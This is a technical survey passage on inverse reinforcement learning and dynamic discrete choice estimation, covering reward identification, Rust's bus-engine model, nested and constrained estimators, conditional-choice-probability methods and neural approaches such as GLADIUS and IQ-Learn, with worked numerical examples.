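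The assumption is false whenever an action itself affects the reward, as buying coffee does. The leader can often detect this, because there are usually more equations than unknowns. In y, for example, both actions end the game, so a reward that depended only on the state would make the follower choose each half the time, but it chooses one of them 88% of the time. If no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest minimizing the squared error, which makes the inferred reward depend on the action as little as possible.

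### Knowing the reward of one action

Economists often fix the reward of a reference action J in every state, usually at zero. The other rewards follow from a single policy. Rearranging the formula for the reward gives

V(s) = r(s,J) − (1/η) log ν(J|s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,J) V(s′).

This is a linear equation, which the leader can solve without planning on the follower's behalf. The state value is high when the follower seldom takes J, because the follower must have a better action available.

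In the two-step example, the follower takes the worse action in y 11.9% of the time. If the leader knows that this action, R and one action in x all have zero reward, then V(y) = −log 0.119 = 2.127, and the leader can recover the reward of L as before.

Suppose that the worse action in y pays −1 and the better one pays 1, but the leader still assumes that the worse one pays zero. The follower goes left 64% of the time, and the leader concludes that L pays 2 when it actually pays 1. If R then changes to lead to x or y with equal probability, the leader predicts that the follower will go left 78% of the time, but it actually does so 69% of the time.

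An outside option, such as buying nothing, may not be a safe choice for J, because its reward may depend on the state. Buying nothing is worse for a buyer with an empty cupboard than for one with a full cupboard.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the leader doesn't need to know the reward of any single action. It is enough to know, for each state, the average reward under some fixed way of choosing actions. Putting all the weight on one action gives the reference action, while equal weights and an average of zero give the convention that rewards in each state sum to zero. The averages can also come from measurements, if the leader has separate data in which it did see the rewards.

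For any averages the leader fixes, exactly one reward has those averages and fits the follower's choices under one policy. Fitting those choices perfectly is therefore no evidence that the averages are right.

### Known features

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the leader has only d weights to find. One policy is enough to identify them if no nonzero combination of the features equals a potential-shaping term. Policies from two environments weaken this requirement, because the weights are then ambiguous only if the same combination equals a shaping term in both environments.

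In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the company's reward depends on its sales, remaining capital and investment. This reduced 8,000 unknown rewards, one for each combination of 400 states and 20 actions, to three weights. The matrix for the two environments, extended to include the features, then had full rank, 803. The leader could recover the weights exactly, with no unknown constant, because no combination of these features is constant.

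The list of features may leave out something the follower cares about. In the two-step example, a leader that omits a feature for R assumes that R pays zero. If the follower gets a positive reward from R, the leader will underestimate the reward for L or overestimate the value of y. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that such mistakes bias the estimated reward and invalidate the confidence intervals for predictions based on it. More data from different policies can expose the mistake, but data from a single policy may not.

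### The constraint of Chen, Wang and Yang

For farsighted followers, Chen and colleagues assume that a known weighted sum of the rewards over the follower's actions is the same constant everywhere:

Σ_b x(b) r(s,a,b) = ς for every state s and leader action a.

The leader knows the weights x(b) and the constant ς. Chen and colleagues suggest, for example, that the average reward over the follower's actions could be 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. They introduce the constraint so that the follower's choices identify the reward. Their proof requires this to split an error in the follower's long-run values into errors at each step.

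Chen and colleagues concede that the constraint loses generality unless the follower is myopic, because shifting one state's rewards can change the earlier choices of a follower that plans ahead.

The constraint excludes the reward in the two-step example, which averages 0.5 at the start, 0 in x and 1 in y. A leader that assumes an average of 0.5 everywhere has to raise both rewards in x by 0.5 and lower both rewards in y by 0.5, which reduces V(y) − V(x) from 1.434 to 0.434. To explain why only 39% of followers go left, the leader then has to conclude that L and R have the same reward.

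| Leader's policy | Follower goes left | Prediction with equal averages |
|---|---|---|
| R leads to y | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| R leads to x or y with equal chance | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| R leads to x | 73.1% | 50.0% |

The constraint rules out states that are better on average than others, so the leader mistakes the follower's wish to reach such a state for a liking for the action that leads there. The leader wouldn't notice this mistake with data from only one policy. With data from two, no reward that satisfies the constraint fits the data from both, and the guarantees of Chen and colleagues no longer apply because they assume that the true reward satisfies the constraint.

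Equal weights would be even less suitable for the coffee shop. The constraint has to hold for every leader action, so raising all the prices by a dollar would have to leave the buyer's average net value unchanged. Putting all the weight on buying nothing would be better, because its reward is plausibly the same at any price, with or without a coupon. The constraint then becomes the assumption that a reference action has a constant reward.

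That choice weakens the theoretical guarantee, because one term in the bound grows with the square of κ, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights. With three actions, κ is 1/3 for equal weights and 1 for a single reference action, so this term becomes at least nine times as large. But a weaker guarantee is better than one that rests on a false assumption. Chen and colleagues leave relaxing the constraint to future work.

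### Which predictions survive a wrong normalisation?

Many rewards can fit the same data, so the analyst may select one by fixing some rewards by convention, which economists call a normalisation. The farmland example of Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed that a false normalisation can reverse the sign of a prediction, so the debate is about which predictions hold even if the normalisation is false.

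Every reward that fits the data gives the same prediction of the follower's choices after the analyst adds known amounts to the rewards or removes an action. Van der Laan and colleagues add that this also holds when the analyst changes how noisy the follower is. For example, doubling η changes the follower's choices in the same way as doubling every reward.

They also prove that the analyst can compare the total rewards of any two fixed policies for the follower without a normalisation, provided the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Potential shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the difference between two totals doesn't change. For example, always going right and then taking the better action in y earns the follower 2, and always going left earns 1. With log ν as the reward, the totals are −0.63 and −1.63, so the difference is still 1. The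 leader could correctly tell the follower how much it would gain by choosing more carefully, even though the leader doesn't know the reward.

The comparison fails if R starts leading to x or y with equal probability. Always going right then earns 1 on average, the same as always going left, but log ν implies an advantage of 0.72 for going right. A change in patience causes similar errors. If γ fell from 1 to 0.5 under the original policy, 57% of followers would go left, while log ν implies that the share would stay at 39%.

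For predictions like these, the leader needs either a normalisation that the follower's true reward satisfies or data from a second environment. If there are more equations than unknowns, the leader can also use the second environment to detect wrong assumptions.

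## How is the likelihood maximised by solving the follower's planning problem?

Even when the leader's data and assumptions determine a unique reward, the leader still has to compute it. The direct method is to solve the follower's planning problem for a candidate reward, adjust the candidate to make the observed actions more likely, and repeat. Economists have used this method since the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers later developed nearly the same procedure from a different starting point.

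### The nested fixed-point algorithm

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided for each bus whether to keep its engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. A worn engine costs more to run and is more likely to break down. A replacement costs thousands of dollars but lowers costs for years, so the decision requires planning.

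The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Suppose that running costs rise by c per bin, that a replacement costs RC, and that a bus moves up j bins in a month with probability p_j. The soft Bellman equation is then

Q(x, keep) = −cx + γ Σ_j p_j V(x + j)

Q(x, replace) = −RC + γ Σ_j p_j V(j)

V(x) = (1/η) log[exp(η Q(x, keep)) + exp(η Q(x, replace))].

Rust measured costs in units of noise (η = 1) and fixed γ at 0.9999 per month. That leaves c and RC to estimate. The algorithm works as follows:

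1. Estimate the probabilities p_j from the odometer readings. The newer buses stayed in the same bin in 30% of months, moved up one bin in 69% and moved up two in 1%.
2. Choose starting values for c and RC.
3. In the inner loop, solve the soft Bellman equation for these values.
4. Compute the probability of each recorded decision, the log-likelihood and its slope.
5. In the outer loop, change c and RC in the direction that raises the log-likelihood, and return to step 3. Stop when the slope is practically zero.

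Rust then estimated all the parameters together, including the p_j, to get correct standard errors.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. If the inner loop only applied the equation repeatedly, it would need about 46,000 sweeps at γ = 0.9999 to reduce the error a hundredfold. Rust's inner loop therefore starts with a few sweeps and then switches to Newton's method. If T(V) is the result of one more sweep and P^ν holds the transition probabilities under the choices that V implies, the Newton step is

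V_new = V + (I − γP^ν)⁻¹ (T(V) − V).

After a few sweeps, V is off by about the same amount k in every state. Another sweep would only reduce this error to γk, whereas the Newton step subtracts k, because T(V) − V is −(1 − γ)k and the inverse matrix multiplies a constant by 1/(1 − γ). The inverse matrix also gives the slope of V with respect to the unknown costs, which step 4 needs.

The Newton step is a form of policy iteration, so its running time also grows with the cube of the number of states. On an IBM PC, Rust's program solved the 90-state problem in about 60 seconds. At that rate, 900 states would take about 17 hours for each candidate. Special structure can reduce the time. A bus never moves up more than two bins in a month, so most of the matrix is zeros, and a routine that used this fact took less than 30 seconds.

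### What the bus records revealed

Rust used 8,156 monthly decisions about 104 buses, including 60 engine replacements. Zurcher did not follow a simple mileage rule, since on one model of bus he replaced engines at anywhere from 121,300 to 387,300 miles.

For the newer buses, the estimate of RC was 11.7 units of noise. According to Zurcher's records, a replacement cost $9,499, so one unit is worth about $810, and η is about 0.0012 per dollar. The hidden monthly shock to each option therefore had a standard deviation of about $1,040. Rust calculated that the newer buses' running costs rose by $3.75 a month for every 5,000 miles (the published coefficients give $3.91), compared with $1.70 for an older model. This difference explained why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though they cost about 25% more to replace.

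Rust also fitted a myopic model, with γ = 0. A myopic manager would pay $9,499 for a replacement only if it saved a similar amount in the same month, so this model can explain the replacements only if old engines are extremely expensive to run. Its coefficients imply that monthly running costs on the newer buses rose by about $126 for every 5,000 miles. An engine with 300,000 miles would then cost about $7,500 a month more to run than a new one. In the farsighted model, the difference is about $230 a month.

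The statistical evidence against myopia is weaker than this comparison suggests. The p-value was 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older model. It was far smaller for all the buses together, but Rust's own tests showed that the two groups should not be pooled. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the data for the older model and found that Rust's program had apparently misclassified about ten monthly mileage changes. With the rebuilt data, the p-value rose from 0.053 to 0.078. According to the data record for what appears to be a later version of the paper, the p-values for all six of Rust's main tests were essentially unchanged.

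The test also depends on the assumption that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage. Rust tried other shapes, with these log-likelihoods for the pooled data:

| Assumed running costs | Farsighted (γ = 0.9999) | Myopic (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in mileage | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any function of mileage | −261.6 | −261.6 |

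The advantage of the farsighted model disappears as the cost function becomes more flexible, because of the ambiguity between patience and rewards. Rust could not estimate γ precisely, and changing it to 0.98 barely changed the fit. The better argument that Zurcher planned ahead is that the running costs in the myopic model are implausible. Rust also showed Zurcher the replacement rates that different models predicted. Zurcher chose the farsighted model's curves in which the monthly rate levels off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles. In the myopic model, the rate passes 20% by 450,000 miles.

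A company selling engine parts to Zurcher would be in the leader's position. Both models predict the same demand at the actual price of parts, because they fit the same records. But the myopic model makes demand much more sensitive to price, so it predicts more sales than the farsighted model at low prices and fewer at high ones. Prices had hardly varied, so a supplier could not have found the right demand curve from past sales alone.

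### Treating the Bellman equation as a constraint

The nested algorithm solves the planning problem to high accuracy even for candidates that it is about to discard. Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, proposed a way to avoid this. They treat the state values as extra unknowns and give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver:

choose θ and V to maximise the log-likelihood, subject to V = T_θ(V).

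Here T_θ is the soft Bellman sweep for a follower with reward weights θ. The constraint has to hold at the solution but not at the optimiser's intermediate steps. The estimates are the same as Rust's because both methods solve the same problem. In simulations based on the bus model, Su and Judd found their method up to 1,000 times faster.

In a comment with the same title, published in 2016, Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues (2015) showed that this advantage came from the version of the nested algorithm that Su and Judd had used. Its inner loop used only sweeps and needed nearly 750,000 of them per estimation at γ = 0.995. Rust's original version, which also used Newton steps, needed about 145 sweeps and 55 Newton steps. Two teams, one including Rust, found this independently and then combined their papers at the editor's request.

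They reran the comparison with 175 states, 6,000 observations and 1,250 runs for each value of γ:

| γ | Constrained method, seconds | Constrained method, runs that converged | Nested method, seconds | Nested method, runs that converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.054 | 1,246 | 0.068 | 1,250 |
| 0.995 | 0.080 | 1,206 | 0.069 | 1,250 |
| 0.9999 | 0.060 | 1,249 | 0.070 | 1,250 |

The nested method is faster than the constrained method in larger samples. According to the trend lines that Iskhakov and colleagues fitted to their timings, the nested method would take about 1.2 seconds with a million observations, and the constrained method about 16. The nested method solves the planning problem without using the data, whereas the constrained solver has to go through the data repeatedly to calculate how the likelihood depends on each of the 175 state values.

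Iskhakov and colleagues still recommend the constrained method for moderate samples, because it requires much less programming. They warn that it may be infeasible for games with a last step, because each step has its own state values, which multiplies the number of unknowns. The nested method handles such games easily, since one backward pass solves the inner problem. The number of unknowns also multiplies when a leader has announced many policies. With 50 policies and 175 states, the constrained solver would have to find 8,750 state values at once, whereas the nested method can take the policies one at a time.

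All these timings come from one small model, and researchers are still developing faster methods. Rawat and Rust describe estimators that Oğuz and Bray introduced in 2026, which rewrite the Bellman equation so that no inner loop is needed. Oğuz and Bray report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold, and their estimators allow the reward to be a neural network.

### The same likelihood from matching features

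In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues approached the problem from another direction, with a method called maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the leader knows only the follower's average feature totals μ. Many policies could have produced them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most random one, so as to assume nothing that the totals don't require:

maximise E_ν[−Σ_t γ^t log ν(b_t|s_t)] subject to E_ν[Σ_t γ^t φ_t] = μ.

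The first expression is the causal entropy, which measures the randomness of the follower's choices and leaves out the randomness of the transitions.

In the two-step example, the follower goes left 39.3% of the time, and 53.4% of episodes include the rewarded action in y. These two totals determine the choice probabilities at the start and in y, but they don't constrain the choice in x, where neither action has a feature. Maximising the entropy gives each action in x a probability of 50%.

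To solve the problem in general, we attach a multiplier to each feature constraint and write θ for the list of multipliers. The function to maximise over policies is then

E_ν[Σ_t γ^t (θ·φ_t − log ν(b_t|s_t))] − θ·μ.

The first part is the objective of a follower with reward θ·φ, η = 1 and a bonus for randomness. The best policy is therefore quantal response, which gives the first part its maximum, E[V₀]. The next step is to choose the θ that minimises E[V₀] − θ·μ. Once the later state values cancel, this difference equals the negative weighted log-likelihood of complete episodes, so minimising it maximises the likelihood. The multipliers are the reward weights, and in the two-step example they equal their true values, 1 and 2.

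With a finite record and random transitions, matching features means maximising the concave substitute that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse, not the likelihood itself.

The algorithm has the same two loops as Rust's. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equation, a forward pass calculates the feature totals that the resulting policy would produce, and the leader then changes θ in proportion to the difference between the observed and predicted totals. If the leader starts with both weights at zero in the two-step example, the predicted totals are 0.5 and 0.25. The observed totals are 0.393 and 0.534, so with a step size of 1 the weights become −0.11 and 0.28. The first weight initially moves the wrong way because the leader doesn't yet know that y is attractive.

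Simple updates like this can be slow. Near the solution, each round removes only about 3% of the error in the slowest direction, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes about 135 rounds. The nested algorithm's outer loop usually estimates the likelihood's curvature from the slopes for individual observations and takes larger steps where the likelihood is flatter. It needed about ten rounds in the simulations by Iskhakov and colleagues.

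### Did the 2008 model assume a myopic follower?

Ziebart and colleagues had published an earlier model in 2008, which uses the shortcut of treating an episode as one big choice among complete paths. Cao and colleagues remark that this model tacitly assumes a myopic agent. We can test this on the two-step example by giving each model the true rewards:

| Leader's policy | Correct share going left | 2008 model | Myopic follower |
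|---|---|---|---|
| R leads to y | 39.3% | 39.3% | 73.1% |
| R leads to x or y with equal chance | 57.0% | 51.1% | 73.1% |
| R leads to x | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The modelled follower's first choice depends on what happens afterwards, so the follower is not myopic in the sense of having γ = 0. Its error in the middle row is that it is too fond of risk, as Gleave and Toyer describe. Calling it myopic would be correct if the model normalised exp(ηr) into probabilities separately in each state, because later rewards would then have no effect on earlier choices.

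The bias towards risk also distorts the estimated reward. If a leader knew the other rewards and used the 2008 model to explain why 57% of followers go left in the middle row, it would estimate the reward for L as 1.24 instead of 1. This hardly matters for route choice, the subject of the 2008 study, because a taxi driver can be fairly sure that a turn will lead into the intended street.

### Updating the reward and the policy together

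In a large problem, solving the soft Bellman equation accurately even once may take too long. The leader can instead keep a running estimate of Q, improve it with a single sweep, take a small step on the reward, and repeat. Each sweep starts from the estimate for the previous reward, which is nearly right if the reward has barely changed.

How small the steps must be depends on γ. Suppose no single reward changes by more than δ in one round. The correct Q then changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), while a sweep multiplies the existing error by at most γ. The error in Q therefore settles at or below δ/(1 − γ)², which is 100δ at γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ at γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, but they suggest that patient followers remain a problem for a single loop, since it saves work in each round but may need many more rounds.

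Zeng and colleagues proved in 2022 that a method of this kind converges. With reward steps proportional to 1/√T over T rounds, the average squared slope of the log-likelihood falls in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof requires the reward to vary smoothly with its parameters and the follower's path to settle quickly into a long-run pattern under any policy. It guarantees only that the slope approaches zero. A point where the slope is zero solves the maximum-entropy problem if the reward is linear in the features, but it may be a poor local solution if the reward is a neural network.

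Practitioners had taken similar shortcuts without such a guarantee. Rawat and Rust describe Guided Cost Learning, a 2016 method for robot control with neural-network rewards. It improves the policy for only a few rounds after each change in the reward.

### How quickly the estimates improve with data

Earlier work on these methods guaranteed that the shortfall in fit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for feature matching with a linear reward, both the shortfall and the squared error in the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n. The typical error in a weight therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it still takes four times as many episodes, as in ordinary regression.

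The result holds even if the follower doesn't visit every state. It also holds if no reward in the model fits the follower exactly, and the estimate then converges to the best available approximation. The data must identify the weights, and n must be large enough. When transitions are random, the number of episodes needed before the guarantee applies can grow with the square of the number of steps in the game.

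The squared error, weighted by the curvature, is about D/n, where D is called the effective dimension. If the model is correct and transitions are certain, D is the number of features divided by η, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that no method can do better except by a constant factor. Random transitions can make D larger. Suppose R leads to x or y with equal chance in the two-step example and the leader records 1,000 episodes. The standard errors are then:

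| | Feature matching | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for L | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Reward for the paying action in y | 0.46 | 0.21 |

D is 5.7 for feature matching and 2 for maximum likelihood. Feature matching is less precise because its estimate of the reward at y can rise when the follower reaches y by luck. In this example, the leader would need three to five times as many episodes to get the same precision from feature matching.

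The likelihood may have several peaks when transitions are random. For large samples, a standard remedy is to find the feature-matching estimate, whose objective has no false peaks, and take one Newton step on the likelihood from there. *Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints* (Fukasawa, 2026) shows that a related class of algorithms also becomes fully efficient after one round if they start from an estimate that converges to the truth. Neither result establishes how large the sample has to be.

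### Route choice in Google Maps

Rawat and Rust believe that the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning is a 2024 study of Google Maps by Barnes and colleagues. The study estimated a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, capturing how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Recommendations based on this reward improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

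The road network has hundreds of millions of states, far too many for Newton steps, and each destination creates a new planning problem. Barnes and colleagues divided the map into regions, simplified the network and limited the number of steps in which the modelled traveller chooses by quantal response. They assume that the traveller then follows the single best route to the destination, which standard route-finding software can calculate quickly.

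This shortcut replaces the log-sum-exp in later state values with a maximum. Kang notes that the two differ by at most the logarithm of the number of actions when η = 1. For other values of η, we divide this bound by η, so the error at each step is small if followers choose precisely but can be large if their choices are noisier. In the two-step example, where η = 1, a leader that treated only the first choice as noisy would set V(x) = 0 and V(y) = 2 and predict that 27% of followers go left instead of 39%.

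The study shows that the approach can work with hundreds of millions of states when transitions are nearly certain and good planning software already exists. It is weaker evidence that the inferred reward is correct in detail, because the model has more than three parameters per recorded trip. Each trip involves many choices, but a reward can still predict routes well while being wrong about many roads.

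## Can the reward be estimated without solving the planning problem each time?

The nested algorithm solves a new planning problem for each candidate reward because the follower's future values depend on the reward. In 1993, the economists Hotz and Miller pointed out that the record contains information about those values, because it shows how the follower behaves in each state it reaches. A leader can therefore estimate the behaviour first, calculate the future values from it, and fit the reward by an ordinary regression. This takes far less computation, but errors in the estimated behaviour carry over to the reward estimate.

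### Reading future values from behaviour

Suppose the follower is a café that decides each month whether to keep or replace its coffee grinder, and the leader is its supplier. If the café keeps a new grinder, there is an even chance that it will be worn by the next month, and a worn one stays worn. Replacing either gives the café a new one the next month. Keeping a new grinder has a reward of 0, keeping a worn one costs c, and replacing either costs RC. With η = 1, γ = 0.9, c = 1 and RC = 3, the soft Bellman equation implies that the café replaces a new grinder in 8.2% of months and a worn one in 30.6%.

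The supplier knows everything except c and RC, and can find them as follows:

1. Estimate the two replacement rates by counting.
2. Take log ratios, which give the differences in Q between keeping and replacing. These are log(0.918/0.082) = 2.41 for a new grinder and log(0.694/0.306) = 0.82 for a worn one.
3. Find the difference in future values. The choice rule gives V(s) = Q(s,b) − log ν(b|s) for any action b. Replacing has the same cost and the same result in both states, so its Q is the same, and V(new) − V(worn) = log 0.306 − log 0.082 = 1.31.
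4. Remove the future values from the differences in Q. For a new grinder, 2.41 = RC − 0.9 × ½ × 1.31, so RC = 3. For a worn one, 0.82 = RC − c − 0.9 × 1.31, so c = 1.

The supplier never solved the soft Bellman equation. Step 3 was especially easy because replacement resets the state. For other problems with a reward that is linear in known features, Rawat and Rust give a general version. It uses F(s,b), the discounted sum of features that the follower can expect after taking action b, and a similar sum E(s,b) of later entropy bonuses. The leader calculates both from the estimated behaviour and then fits θ in

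ν_θ(b|s) ∝ exp(η[F(s,b)·θ + E(s,b)]).

With d features, this requires solving d + 1 systems of linear equations once. F and E then stay fixed while θ varies, so the problem is a logistic regression with a concave log-likelihood, as for a myopic follower. For the café, the log-odds of keeping a new grinder become 0.87RC − 0.40c + 0.19, and those of keeping a worn one 0.74RC − 1.79c + 0.38. Setting them equal to 2.41 and 0.82 gives the same costs as before.

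With 50 recorded policies, the leader solves 50 sets of linear equations instead of solving a planning problem for every combination of policy and candidate reward. But the follower behaves differently under each policy, so the leader has to estimate 50 sets of choice probabilities, each from a fraction of the data.

### Errors from the first step

The logarithm of a small probability is hard to estimate. If the supplier has seen only 20 months with a new grinder, there is an 18% chance that the café never replaced one. In that case, the estimated replacement rate is zero and its logarithm is negative infinity. Even with 100 months in each state, the standard error of V(new) − V(worn) is about 0.37, more than a quarter of the true difference. Smoothing the estimates avoids zeros but introduces other errors.

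Suppose smoothing leads the supplier to estimate the replacement rate for new grinders as 12% when it calculates future values. The shortcut in step 3 then gives a difference in value of 0.94 instead of 1.31, and the supplier estimates RC as 2.83 and c as 1.17. The general version, with F and E, gives 3.00 and 1.00 from the same faulty rate. The general version averages over all the café's possible actions, whereas the shortcut relies on the logarithm of one rare action's probability. The café's true policy maximises its objective, so a small error in that policy hardly changes the average.

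Aguirregabiria and Mira used this property in 2002 to show that noise in the first step does not affect the precision of their estimator in large samples. For smaller samples, they proposed repeating the procedure. The leader fits the reward, calculates the fitted model's choice probabilities, uses them to update the future values, and fits the reward again.

For example, suppose the supplier starts from the bad guess that the café replaces 30% of grinders whether they are new or worn. The first round gives RC = 2.91 and c = 1.09. The fitted model matches the recorded rates of 8.2% and 30.6%, and a second round using those rates gives RC = 3.00 and c = 1.00. If the rounds converge, they give the same estimate as the nested algorithm. Rawat and Rust describe the repeated version as faster than the nested algorithm, but slower and more precise than a single round.

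Every version so far requires the transition probabilities, and repeating the procedure doesn't correct mistakes in them. These mistakes distort the reward, as they do with the nested algorithm, and are hard to avoid when the state has many dimensions. Kang notes that the error of a standard flexible estimate of the transition probabilities shrinks only as N^(−k/d), where N is the number of observations, d is now the number of dimensions of the state and k depends on how smooth the probabilities are. In large problems, Hotz and Miller's approach therefore avoids much of the computation but may need an impractical amount of data.

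### Why one sampled next state causes bias

Each record includes the state that actually followed, so it is tempting to use that state's value in place of the expected next value. The leader would then choose Q to make the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation as small as possible. But for any state and action,

E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s′)).

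The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error, which the leader wants to minimise. The second term comes from randomness in the transitions, and more data doesn't remove it. In the café example, a new grinder is worth −5.04 and a worn one −6.35. After a month of keeping a new grinder, the variance of the next value is 0.43, so the sampled squared error averages 0.81 × 0.43 = 0.35 even at the true Q.

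A constant 0.35 would not change which Q minimises the error, but the variance depends on Q, so the leader can reduce it by making the values of the two states more alike. Suppose the supplier knows both rewards for keeping a grinder and has unlimited data. If it minimises the sampled squared error over all the months when the café kept its grinder, it finds a difference in value of 0.58 instead of 1.31. It then concludes that replacement costs 2.88 for a new grinder and 2.15 for a worn one, when both cost 3.

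Two independent next states from the same starting point would solve the problem, but a record contains only one. The leader can instead hold the next-state values fixed while fitting Q, then update them and repeat. The variance then doesn't depend on the Q being fitted. Adusumilli and Eckardt adapted this idea to dynamic discrete choice in 2019, but Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain point out in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2026) that such iterations can diverge even with unlimited data.

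### The empirical-risk method

Kang and colleagues instead estimate the variance and subtract it. They assume that the leader knows the reward of one anchor action J in each state. With η = 1, they choose Q to minimise the average over the record of

−log ν_Q(b|s) + 1[b = J] × { (r(s,J) + γV_Q(s′) − Q(s,J))² − γ²(V_Q(s′) − ζ(s,J))² }.

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, which determines the differences in Q within each state. The term in braces applies only when the follower takes the anchor action, and it determines the level of Q in each state. The leader fits ζ(s,b), which predicts the value of the next state, by regression on the next states in the record. When ζ equals the true average, the last part equals the variance term exactly, so the bias disappears.

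The reward is then r(s,b) = Q(s,b) − γζ(s,b). For keeping a new grinder, ζ is −5.70, halfway between the two possible values, and Q is −5.13, which gives the correct reward of 0. The leader has to learn only the average ζ for each state and action, not the probability of every possible next state. It still needs the new transition probabilities to predict the follower's response to a policy that changes them.

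Their algorithm, GLADIUS, represents Q and ζ with neural networks and improves them alternately. The objective isn't convex, but Kang and colleagues prove that it satisfies a weaker condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Under this condition, the squared slope is at least proportional to the objective's distance above its minimum value, so the slope is zero only at a minimum. The error in Q then shrinks as 1/√N with N observations. The part of this error due to stopping the algorithm early shrinks, at best, as one over the fourth root of the number of steps.

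The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q and that its parameters can adjust the outputs at all recorded states independently. Very wide networks meet the second condition with high probability, but the network in the experiments had only two hidden layers of ten units each. In the larger tests, it had far fewer parameters than there were distinct recorded states, so the guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

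### How it performed

Kang and colleagues simulated a simplified version of Rust's bus problem with 20 mileage levels, γ = 0.95 and 100 decisions per bus. They measured the average percentage error in the reward over the states and actions that occurred:

| Buses | Nested algorithm | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
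| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | Out of memory | 119 | 46 |

The nested algorithm and ML-IRL, another likelihood method, were given the true transition probabilities and the correct form of the cost function, which rises linearly with mileage. SAmQ groups similar states before solving the planning problem. Behavioural cloning fits only the choice probabilities.

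Surprisingly, GLADIUS did better than two likelihood methods that had more information about the problem. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven data, since most buses had low mileage. GLADIUS may also have done better because it uses the known reward of the anchor action, while the likelihood methods seem to have estimated both costs. The measure also gives little weight to rare states. At mileage level 10, where the true reward for keeping the engine is −10, GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and the nested algorithm −10.12. A leader whose new policy would bring the follower into unfamiliar states might therefore prefer the nested algorithm, provided the leader knows the form of the reward.

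Kang and colleagues also added irrelevant variables to the state, using records of 1,000 buses. GLADIUS had an error of 1.2% with two extra variables, 2.5% with five, 6.1% with 20 and 11.4% with 100. SAmQ had an error of 1.8% with two and 2.8% with five, and they report no SAmQ results for 20 or more.

These tests are probably a weak check of the variance correction. In the bus model the usual anchor action is replacement, which always resets the mileage. The extra variables change at random but don't affect the true values. If Kang and colleagues used this anchor, the next value after replacement was certain at the true Q, and there was almost no variance to correct. A harder test would need an anchor action whose uncertain consequences matter to the follower.

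### What IQ-Learn and adversarial methods identify

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, also searches directly for Q. With η = 1 and without its penalty on large rewards, it maximises

E[Q(s,b) − γV(s′)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)],

where the first average gives step t a weight proportional to γ^t. The later values cancel just as they do in the likelihood of complete episodes. This leaves the average of Q − V, which is the log-likelihood of the choices. Matching it perfectly fixes the choice probabilities but not the level of Q in each state. For example, adding 10 to both action values for a worn grinder wouldn't change the predicted replacement rates, but it would lower the implied reward for keeping a new grinder by 4.5.

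The penalty selects one reward from this family, but not necessarily the follower's. Kang and colleagues warn that the resulting Q may not satisfy the Bellman equation, so subtracting future values from it is not a valid way to find the reward. This explains why IQ-Learn's error in the table stayed above 110% even with a hundred times more data. IQ-Learn may still have predicted the choices well despite this error. A leader that knew the anchor rewards could calculate the other rewards from the fitted choice probabilities.

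Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from Fu, Luo and Levine, trains a classifier to distinguish the follower's recorded transitions from those of a simulated policy. The simulated policy in turn learns to fool the classifier. The classifier gives each transition a score

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h the state value. It then puts the probability that the transition came from the follower at exp(f)/(exp(f) + ν(b|s)), where ν is the simulated policy. Once that policy matches the follower, the best classifier can do no better than 50%, so f must equal log ν(b|s).

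As Kang explains, this is the same information that Hotz and Miller obtain from choice frequencies. Treating g as the reward is safe only if the reward depends on the state alone, deterministic transitions link all the states, and training reaches its exact solution.

With uncertain transitions, even the score may be impossible to match. The log-probability of keeping a new grinder is −0.09 whether or not the grinder then wears out, but if h were the true state value, f would differ by 0.9 × 1.31 = 1.18 between the two outcomes. A variant by Zhan and colleagues solves this matching problem by replacing h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the transitions, although the reward may still be ambiguous. The method also needs a simulator or permission to try out policies, and a leader with only past records may have neither.

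### Confidence intervals with flexible first steps

A leader also needs to know how precise its predictions are. This is hard to work out with flexible methods because smoothing introduces errors that ordinary standard errors don't include. Van der Laan and colleagues, in work first released in December 2025, develop a correction for these errors. It applies to the difference in total reward between two policies for the follower, to the effect of removing an action, and to the reward itself once the leader has fixed a normalisation.

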